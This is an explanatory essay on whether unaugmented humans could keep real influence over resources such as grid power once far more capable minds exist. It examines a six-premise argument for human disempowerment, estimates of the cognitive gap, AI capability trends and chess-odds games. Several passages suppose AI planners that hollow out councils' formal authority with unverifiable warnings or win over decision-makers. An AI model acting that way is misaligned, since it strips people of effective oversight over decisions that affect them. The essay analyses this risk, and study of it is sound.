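# Human influence over resources in a world of far more capable minds

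## The question and the argument behind it

Minds far more capable than any living person may one day exist. They could be AI systems, computer emulations of human brains, or people who have enhanced their brains with new technology. Unenhanced people would share a world with them and would still need land, energy, materials and money. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether these people could continue to understand, check or steer decisions about who or what uses these resources and computing power.

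Suppose a region's electricity grid has 1,000 megawatts to spare, and builders who want it for homes and technology companies that want it for data centres have together asked for 3,000. Minds far more capable than any resident plan the grid, and they give 700 megawatts to the data centres and 300 to the homes. They base this decision on forecasts of weather and migration, the condition of every transformer and the terms of many thousands of contracts, which is more than a resident could read in a lifetime.

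People already make this kind of decision without such planners. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) reports that parts of the grid in the west London boroughs of Hillingdon, Hounslow and Ealing have reached full capacity since 2022, and that the shortage halted new housing for a time. A single data centre sometimes needs as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Mondaq's *Nye regler for elnettet vedtaget* (2026) describes how Denmark's parliament voted on 1 October 2026 to replace first come, first served with four ranked categories. New households, small businesses and functions critical to society are at the top, and data centres are at the bottom. Lisbeth Torfing, energy spokesperson of the left-wing party Enhedslisten, welcomed that order in the energy ministry's announcement of the vote, Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet's *Bredt flertal har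 stemt for akutplanen for elnettet* (2026).

Britain leaned the other way four weeks later, when its government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a bargain with the companies that build data centres. Data centres that ministers judge "strategic" will get help to the front of the queue for grid power if they meet tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security, as Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains. Data centres account for about 73 gigawatts of that queue, while the whole country's peak demand in 2025 was about 45 gigawatts. The finance minister, John Healey, wanted sensitive data from public services and the armed forces to stay in Britain, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*. Danes and Britons can understand these reasons and vote accordingly if they dislike them, but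 it is much less clear what the residents of the imagined region could do.

### Who the more capable minds would be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defined a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He listed three general central capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Someone still vigorous at 170 with an ordinary intellect would qualify, but residents could follow that person's plans for the grid as well as anyone else's. Cognition is the capacity that creates the difficulty. A posthuman mind, then, is one whose general cognitive capacity greatly exceeds what any present human can reach without new technology.

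A posthuman mind must be much more capable than the best living mathematician or strategist, so a machine that only equalled the best people at everything would not qualify. Its ability must also be general, which rules out a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else.

Bostrom imagined a person who gradually becomes posthuman. At first she concentrates better and remembers more, and her old friends still enjoy her company. By her 170th birthday she speaks a language that grew out of English and expresses thoughts that "unaugmented humans" could not think. An unaugmented human is a person whose own cognition has not been enhanced by new technology. Using outside tools or advisers does not count as augmentation, so a resident who consults an AI system about the grid plan is still unaugmented. Bostrom argued that a posthuman life could be very good for the person living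 it. He expressly set aside the social consequences, including conflict between humans and posthumans, and the question of who would control the electricity is one of them.

David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, defined posthumans differently. He objected that Bostrom's definition is value-laden because it describes them as having more of the capacities that people already prize. A successor to humanity might instead gain powers that people have no concept of and lose some that people have. One of his examples is a community of thinkers who share a rich, non-linguistic medium of thought and no longer hold beliefs that a sentence can express.

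Roden defines the posthuman in relation to the Wide Human, his term for the interlocking system of people, languages, legal codes, cities and machines. Farm animals and toothbrushes belong to it because they depend on the system and help it work. A posthuman is something that came out of this system and became able, through technical change, to function and reproduce outside it, or a descendant of such a thing. Roden calls this break a disconnection.

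The two definitions classify some minds differently in cases that matter for resources, because Bostrom's depends on how capable a mind is and Roden's on how far it still needs people. If the grid planners run on servers that human engineers repair and human-run power stations supply, they still belong to the Wide Human, however brilliant they are. They are then posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's. A machine of modest intelligence that mined its own materials and built its own copies would be posthuman only by Roden's definition, though he thought that beings less able than humans were unlikely to break away from the Wide Human. The term "posthuman mind" follows Bostrom here because the worry about the grid begins with capability. Whether the planners could manage without the residents is a separate question, but it matters because people have something to bargain with while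 the planners need them.

A posthuman mind could be an AI system, an emulated brain or an enhanced person. An emulated brain is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think as that brain would. An enhanced person has a biological brain improved by drugs, genetic changes or implants. The three would probably enter a contest over resources from different positions. An enhanced person already has citizenship, a bank account and a vote. An AI system starts out as somebody's property or agent, and no legislature has settled the legal status of an emulated brain.

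The cognitive gap is the difference in speed, number and quality of thought between unaugmented humans and posthuman minds. Bostrom put no figure on "greatly exceeding", and there is no agreed figure for general intelligence. Playing strength in games can be measured with the Elo rating, which chess federations use. The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 9%, and with a gap of 800 points, about 1%.

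### Authority, influence and benefit

Control over something like the grid can mean several things. One is formal authority, the recognised right to decide, such as ownership, a vote or a veto. Suppose the region's elected council must sign every grid plan before it takes effect. The planners bring a single plan and warn that any other would cause blackouts. The councillors cannot tell whether the warning is true, so they sign, and they would have signed just as readily if the plan had given 700 megawatts to the homes. Household bills then go up, including the councillors' own. The councillors had formal authority, but their wishes did not affect the outcome, and they ended up worse off.

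Effective influence is how far the outcome would change if a person's considered wishes changed. People can have it without any formal right. Legal 500 warns investors that local opposition can affect the schedules and running costs of British data centres. Neighbours with no vote on a grid connection might, for example, delay a site by a year through protests. Their wishes would have made a difference, because the site would have opened on time if they had welcomed it. But they may still gain nothing if the data centre eventually opens and their bills and street are the same as they would have been without the protests.

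Benefit is the good that an allocation does for someone, and it can reach people who have neither of the other two. Mondaq notes that under the new Danish rules, network companies considering whether to turn a data centre away may take into account expected needs of higher priority, even if nobody has yet applied to have those needs met. A couple who now live abroad and will move to Denmark in 2031 may therefore find a connection available, although they had no vote on the law and took no part in the debate.

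Effective influence is the hardest of these to observe, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. An outcome that matches people's wishes is weak evidence of it, since the planners may already have wanted the same thing or may have talked the residents into wanting it. Because of this second possibility, the definition refers to considered wishes, which are those people would hold after reflection and with a fair view of the facts. Effective influence also depends on how many people change their minds. In an electorate of a million, a change of mind by one person almost never alters the result, but a change by half the electorate nearly always does. Disempowerment means that people as a whole lose most of their effective influence, not that a single voter has little.

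### Understanding a decision and checking it

A person understands a decision when they grasp the reasons for it well enough to explain it and to say what would change it. Decisions made under the Danish ranking easily meet this standard. Suppose a network company refuses to connect a data centre. A resident can explain that data centres come last and that this one would have taken capacity that homes need. The resident can also say what would have changed the decision. The categories are not a fixed queue, so the data centre could have been connected if there had been room for it without displacing anything of higher priority, and using the grid more flexibly might have helped its case. It could also have moved to the top category if, for example, a hospital could not have kept running without it.

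Checking a decision means establishing by a reliable procedure that it is acceptable, whether or not one understands it. Denmark's draft rules, which went out for consultation in August 2026, also provide for this by letting applicants appeal against a refusal to the Danish Utility Regulator, according to Mondaq's *New Prioritisation Model For The Electricity Grid* (2026). An applicant who does not understand the technical grounds can still learn from the appeal whether the refusal stands.

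Understanding and checking can each occur without the other. A resident of the imagined region might be unable to follow any of the planners' reasoning but still add up the megawatts in the plan, confirm that they total no more than 1,000, and read the meters after a winter to see whether the homes had power. These checks would not reveal, for instance, that a different plan could have supplied twice as many homes. Another resident might understand the explanation that an ageing substation limits the supply to new homes, but have no way to find out whether the substation is really at its limit.

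### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that unaugmented humans would lose their say over resources runs as follows.

1. The cognitive gap would be vast, and it would decide contests over resources.
2. Unaugmented humans could not understand the decisions that posthuman minds made about resources.
3. They could not check those decisions.
4. They could not direct the agents on which they depended, even with the help of AI systems.
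5. Property and votes would then keep their form and lose their force.
6. The loss would be permanent, and it would be bad.

The first premise makes two claims, one about how large the gap in ability would be and one about how much it would affect who controls resources. Someone could accept that the grid planners think incomparably better than the residents and still doubt that this determines who gets the electricity, because the residents own the land under the cables.

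The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was an early source for the idea that people could not understand such minds. He argued in 1993 that technology for making minds cleverer than ours would end human dominion over the planet. Roden takes from Vinge the worry that people might be unable to follow posthuman thoughts at all, but denies that such thoughts must be beyond us in principle. He also cites Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 matches supply with demand too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to keep up. People drop out of that economy because they are too slow, whether or not they could have followed a given trade with enough time.

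The argument needs separate premises about understanding and checking because either might be enough on its own. If residents could reliably check the grid plan, they would know when to use the council's veto, and it would matter less that they couldn't understand the reasoning.

The fourth premise is about steering the planners before they decide. A principal is someone for whom another party, the agent, makes or carries out decisions. Here the residents are the principals and the planners are their agents. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals want. The words "even with the help of AI systems" are there to answer an obvious objection to the whole argument, that the residents could get an AI adviser as clever as the planners to read the plan for them. The adviser would be another agent that knows more than the people it works for, and the residents would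 have to direct it too.

If all this holds, people can lose their influence without anyone abolishing anything. The residents keep their houses and their shares in the grid company. They still elect the council every four years, and the council signs the plans. They keep their formal authority but lose effective influence, as the fifth premise describes. The planners need not be hostile. Planners who cared for the residents and acted on their own view of what was good for the residents would leave them with just as little influence as planners who did not care.

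The last premise combines a prediction, that no realistic way to regain the lost influence would remain, with a value judgement. Kindly planners might give a resident a warm house and a falling electricity bill for life, but no influence. Anyone who calls her situation bad has to explain what she is missing.

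## How large the cognitive gap could be

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways a mind could outdo people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, even if it is no faster at ordinary ones.

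The grid planners might have any or all of these advantages, and each needs its own measure. For speed, the measure is how long the same work takes. For a collective, it is the number of minds and how well their efforts add up. Quality is harder to measure because it requires finding problems that people fail to solve however much time and help they get.

### Speed

Bostrom noted that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, or ten million times as often. If a mind on a computer thought ten million times faster than a person, it would get through eighty years of human thought in about four minutes.

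That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ratio compares only the speeds of individual parts. In one tick, a processor core performs a few simple operations, such as adding two numbers. The brain has about 100 billion neurons working at the same time, and a computer imitating them would need a great many ticks to do what they do together in a moment. It makes more sense to compare how much computing the brain and the computer each do per second.

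Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain at any task it can perform. He measured this in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. The method he trusted most starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. He thought an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below the peak of 200, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

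After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17. If it could divide the work perfectly among its processors, it could run a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s 400 times faster than a person thinks, but would take about 40 minutes to produce one second of thought for a mind that needs 10^21. Carlsmith also warned that the right software may be very hard to create, and his estimates leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine.

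Human speed can also be estimated from behaviour, without any assumptions about neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put it at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their simplest case is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so

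2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s.

Finger speed does not seem to be the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Other activities in the same survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

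The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the limit fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports their view that this control carries most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that the total would be vastly higher if it included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024).

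Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits include only differences that change the result of a task. Pressing a key harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing. A person turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, while the hand makes many small adjustments that the measure excludes. The narrow figure is the relevant one for resource allocation, because a councillor has to read a plan and decide, and physical coordination does not help with that.

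At the five bits per word used for the typist, an AI system that writes 50 words a second produces 250 bits a second, 25 times the typist's rate. This doesn't show that the system thinks 25 times faster, because the amount of output doesn't measure the amount of thought behind it. A photocopier produces more text than either without thinking, and a judge who thinks for a month before answering yes or no produces one bit.

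So nobody can say how fast a posthuman mind would run, but suppose the grid planners think 1,000 times faster than a person, a figure chosen only to make the sums easy. For them, a ten-minute phone call with a resident would last about a week, a day would last 2.7 years, and the wait between monthly council meetings would last more than 80 years. A councillor's four-year term would last 4,000 years, about the time since the first kings of Babylon. The planners would still have to wait for a new transformer to arrive, and the next section considers how much such delays reduce the value of fast thought.

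### Number

A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a computer can copy a program in minutes. Anyone who can build one digital planner can therefore run as many copies as the available computers can support.

The number of people needed just to read what so many minds wrote gives some idea of the scale. Assume that one company runs 30,000 AI agents at once, an agent being an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself. Assume also that each agent writes 50 words a second, day and night, and that a human reader manages 240 words a minute for eight hours a day. The agents are hypothetical, but the reading speed is realistic: Xie and Alanwar cite 238 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction. Then:

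- The agents write 30,000 × 50 × 86,400 words a day, or about 130 billion.
- One reader gets through 240 × 60 × 8 words a day, or 115,200.
- Reading one day's output within a day takes about 1.1 million people.

If AI agents wrote all day, it would take about 1.1 million people to read everything they produced. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Agents spend much of their time waiting for other programs to finish, and if they wrote for only a tenth of the day, about 110,000 readers would be enough. If 99% of that text were routine and nobody needed to read it, the number would fall to about 1,100, which a large company could employ, though somebody would first have to pick out the 1% that mattered.

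More minds do not bring a proportional gain in what they can achieve. A person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Computer scientists express the general point as Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to be done in sequence and N workers divide the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

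1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 5% of the work on a grid plan has to be done in sequence, 30,000 planners would finish it about 20 times as fast as one planner, and a million planners would be barely faster than 30,000.

Readers of the guide disagreed about how far this applies to discovery. One pointed out that there may be 1,000 times as many trained composers today as in the eighteenth century, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. He thought that fields are badly organised and can absorb only so much new work. Others replied that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. Both explanations would also apply to digital minds, although copies of one program might cooperate better than people, since they could share memories and start with the same aims.

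### Quality

A chimpanzee could not plan an electricity grid even with a thousand years, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees. Bostrom used the gap between people and other animals to illustrate a difference in quality of intelligence. If the planners were as far beyond the residents in intelligence as the residents are beyond chimpanzees, the residents would gain nothing from a longer consultation or a bigger committee.

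But people, unlike chimpanzees, can follow written instructions of any length. Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on what a human clerk does with pencil and paper, and a patient clerk can carry out any step that a digital computer can. If the planners are computer programs, people could in principle work through all of their reasoning by hand, so none of it would be beyond people in the way that a contract is beyond a chimpanzee.

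In practice this would take far too long. Suppose a planner performs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and a clerk performs one every ten seconds without sleeping. The clerk would need more than 300 million years to reproduce one second of the planner's thought. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they would need about two weeks. The objection therefore turns a gap in quality into a gap in speed without making it smaller. It also leaves open whether a clerk who finished the steps would have understood anything.

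Bostrom thought each of the three advantages could lead to the others. A very fast mind of ordinary quality might use its extra time to design a better mind, and a large enough group might also design one. He called this indirect reach and thought it was the same for all three, although they differ in what they make possible directly.

No existing scale for the quality of intelligence extends beyond people. An IQ score shows only how someone compares with other people, so the IQ of 10,000 that writers sometimes say a future machine might have is meaningless. Test designers set the average at 100 and choose the scale so that about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of it. On that scale, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, which would correspond to one person in a population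 so large that writing its size would take more than 94,000 digits. IQ also does not measure an amount of intelligence, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

Elo ratings have no such limit, because chess programs that have surpassed every human player can still earn ratings by playing one another. But each rating measures skill at only one game.

Small differences in quality may still have large effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. Some of that difference probably comes from luck and reputation, so it is only weak evidence about ability.

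### How capable AI systems are now

AI systems are the only candidates for posthuman minds whose progress anyone measures regularly. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes for a task that takes an expert an hour. The horizon therefore measures how long and involved a task the system can manage, not how fast it thinks.

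Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the system's horizon is h, the curve gives the system's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the length of the task in place of the opponent's strength.

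GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning that it has an even chance of completing tasks that take people that long. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes, and in February 2026 METR estimated 14 hours 30 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about an hour, so an employer who gave it nearly two days' work would have had to accept an even chance of failure.

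The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had few tasks that take people more than a working day, so its longest estimates depended on a few results and the shape of the fitted curve. After METR corrected its method in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

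Changing the tasks can also change the results substantially, even when the AI systems stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Horizons of different lengths are also hard to compare. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive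 on the chart than it was.

In November 2026 METR published results that include longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented evidence on the skills that AI research needs and concluded that these are also getting harder to measure. Systems did best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning an electricity grid involves both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a plan overloads a cable, but not whether homes should come before data centres.

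Most of these systems reason by writing out their steps, but some researchers measure what they can do without writing any. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written steps at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is also rough, because Astra solved nearly everything in the collection. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons would reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

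All these horizons use human working time as their unit, so they cannot measure a system's ability to do things no person could do in any amount of time. The results show AI systems catching up with people on some kinds of work and lagging on others, but they cannot show how far beyond people a later system might go.

### How fast the gap could grow

Forethought estimated how quickly the total thinking done by AI systems is growing. The computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each year efficiency improvements let the same computing power run about 10 times as many systems of a given ability. Together, these allow the number of systems to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

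At first this growth has little effect, because AI systems contribute only a small part of the world's research. Forethought expects them to match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. It then considers two scenarios for the ten years after that.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | no growth | 2 times a year |
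| Efficiency of the software | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Computing power for running AI systems | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Total AI research effort | 5 times a year | 25 times a year |
| Increase over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

The aggressive scenario depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better systems then improve it further. Forethought gives roughly even odds that such a loop would make progress accelerate. Otherwise, each improvement might make the next harder to find, and progress would soon level off.

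A ten-million-fold increase in research effort would bring a less than ten-million-fold increase in progress, because discoveries become harder as a field matures, researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and experiments take time. Forethought accounts for these limits and estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in effort over ten years would be enough to produce a century of technological progress in that decade. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that threshold by a wide margin. But the calculation assumes AI systems that can do nearly everything a human researcher does, and METR's results suggest that judgement may be the hardest of those abilities to achieve.

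There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this figure. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight and noted that a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

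The doubling is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and that the scores come from tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

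In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the usual charts overstate both what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He compares the charts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier and have no clear test of success prepared in advance. AI systems completed far shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that they could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted. This growth data covers only a few months at one company, but it comes from the kind of work that the forecasts are meant to be about.

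Others expect a slowdown because money and computing power will run short. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks and learns from its successes. Developers used little computing power for this at first, so they could multiply the amount quickly, but they can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. Forethought likewise expects the largest training runs to run into limits on electricity and other inputs after growing by another factor of about 10,000.

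These arguments are mainly about timing. An ability that grew tenfold a year would increase a thousandfold in three years, and one that doubled each year would take ten years to do the same. In either case, a power transformer the region installed today would probably still be in service. A lower limit on ability would matter more to the residents than a later date, but a slowdown in present methods would not show that such a limit exists, because other methods might still go further.

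## What a cognitive advantage is worth against a head start in resources

The grid planners would start out owning almost nothing, however capable they became. People and their institutions hold the land, the power stations, the money and the computers the planners would run on. According to the first premise, the cognitive gap would still decide contests over resources, but that depends on how large a material lead a better mind can overcome.

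Chess players have long made this trade-off by giving odds, which means that the stronger player in a mismatch starts without one of the usual pieces. By convention a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally has 39 points besides the king. The strongest players today are computer programs called engines. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* rates Stockfish, one of the best, at 3700, against a human record of 2882. With equal pieces, the record holder would expect to score less than 1% against it.

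### What engines can give away

In April 2020 David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster and economist, played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon put Komodo's advantage in strength at 900 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 99.5 out of 100 in ordinary chess. He won 5–1. In a survey before the match, about three-quarters of respondents expected the engine to win by a wide margin, and very few predicted a close match. Smerdon suspected that most of them had considered only the difference in strength or only the missing knight, because the two are hard to compare.

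A much weaker player can also beat an engine if the engine starts with a large enough handicap. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reports games that its author, an amateur rated about 1100, played against Stockfish 14, rated 3549. The gap in ratings gave him a theoretical one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it lost about half the time. Without a rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he managed a draw, and he needed some 30 more games to win one.

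Stockfish was not built for such games. An ordinary engine searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies, and rates each move as if the opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it therefore rejects traps that a perfect opponent would avoid, even if a human opponent would fall into them.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed this assumption. After his program has examined an opponent's options a set number of times, it stops refining its guess about the reply. It then assumes that the opponent chooses among good and bad replies in fixed proportions, while it continues to search for its own best move. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent, with these results:

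| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the engine play worse, because it got better at finding the refutations to its own traps. The new method added about 150 Elo points against people online. A good part of the benefit of being cleverer came from knowing what mistakes the opponent tends to make.

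Leela, the engine that uses this method, comes from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. In May 2025 it played Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, at knight odds in blitz games of three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Nakamura lost 14–2, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* calls this a good result, since other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games. He then tried rook odds and lost 9.5–4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo and now runs the Leela odds programs.

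A stricter test followed in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games at rook odds, meaning that Leela started each game without one of its rooks. The human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and they were playing for prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to an advantage of 155 points. Since the opponents' average rating was 2166, Leela performed like a player rated 2321, a level few club players ever reach.

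So a piece isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. An older calculation in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* valued a pawn at 200 Elo points and concluded that AlphaZero, a self-taught engine from 2017, would play at about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster should have beaten it easily at that rating. But by the end of 2025, according to a Leela Chess Zero estimate, a person needed nearly the strength of an international master, typically about 2400, just to break even at queen odds in blitz. The calculation did not allow for engines getting better at playing with less material than their opponents.

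### Complicated positions and short clocks

Leela usually wins by keeping many pieces on the board and many threats in play until the person overlooks something, rather than through one brilliant plan. In Chessdom's report, Nakamura described the experience as "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy score, which measures how closely a player's moves match an engine's judgement, below 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%.

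The side with more material wants the opposite, because every equal exchange makes its lead proportionally larger. At queen odds the amateur began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and there would be fewer pieces left to set traps with. Smerdon gave up pawns to force such exchanges. He also used openings that locked the centre of the board, which can help a weaker player too. In the discussion below Kaufman's report, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, whose online rating was 2082, posted rook-odds games in which he closed the position and moved his king back and forth until Leela accepted a draw. He drew five games in all and lost the other nine.

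If this carries over to resources, people who own most of them should prefer simple arrangements. The region's council might be safer leasing land to the planners at a fixed rent than signing a 4,000-clause contract that promised more.

People also need time to use a lead. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. A player with a 588-point advantage is expected to score about 97%. Some of the gap may come from the difference in opponents, since the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings, and Leela performed at 2417 against those with titles. Even so, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, the same change of speed is usually worth about 500 points in chess without odds.

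Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz proves little because people make many careless mistakes in it. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agreed that the engine's performance would fall by several hundred points in long games. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, had suggested that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would give Nakamura an even match at knight odds. But he denied that carelessness explained all the losses, since Leela also won by exploiting a series of small errors.

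A rule that gave the council three months to consider every grid plan would be the residents' equivalent of a longer clock. Physical delays would also give them some time. Suppose a substation takes one month to plan and 24 months to build. Planners who thought 1,000 times faster than people would cut the total from 25 months to just over 24, so their speed would barely change the opening date. But it would help them a great deal in a negotiation, where nothing has to be built. During those 24 months, they could prepare an answer to every objection the council might raise about the next hundred sites.

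### Where chess differs from a contest over resources

A chess engine without a rook still has 34 of its 39 points of material. AI planners that owned nothing would be much further behind, and they would also depend on people for electricity and repairs. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* assumes that its author could beat an engine that had only a king and three pawns. It also notes that an AI system caught early might face the combined armed forces of the world. In this respect, the chess results understate how well people could do.

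They also understate it because the players in Jerusalem had no engines of their own. The rules of chess forbade them from using one, but no such rule applies to a contest over an electricity grid. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that a powerful AI system should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with people alone, although the residents would need tools they could rely on.

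The fixed rules of chess mostly protect the weaker player, because an engine can't invent a new piece or take over the opponent's. The planners might develop a new technology or win over half the council. But people who hold formal authority can change the rules too. Readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* debated Operation Bernhard, the Nazi scheme to forge British banknotes. One thought such a plan could have wrecked the economy. Another replied that the government could have issued safer notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes. The council might likewise cancel the contract if it noticed a ruinous clause and the courts agreed.

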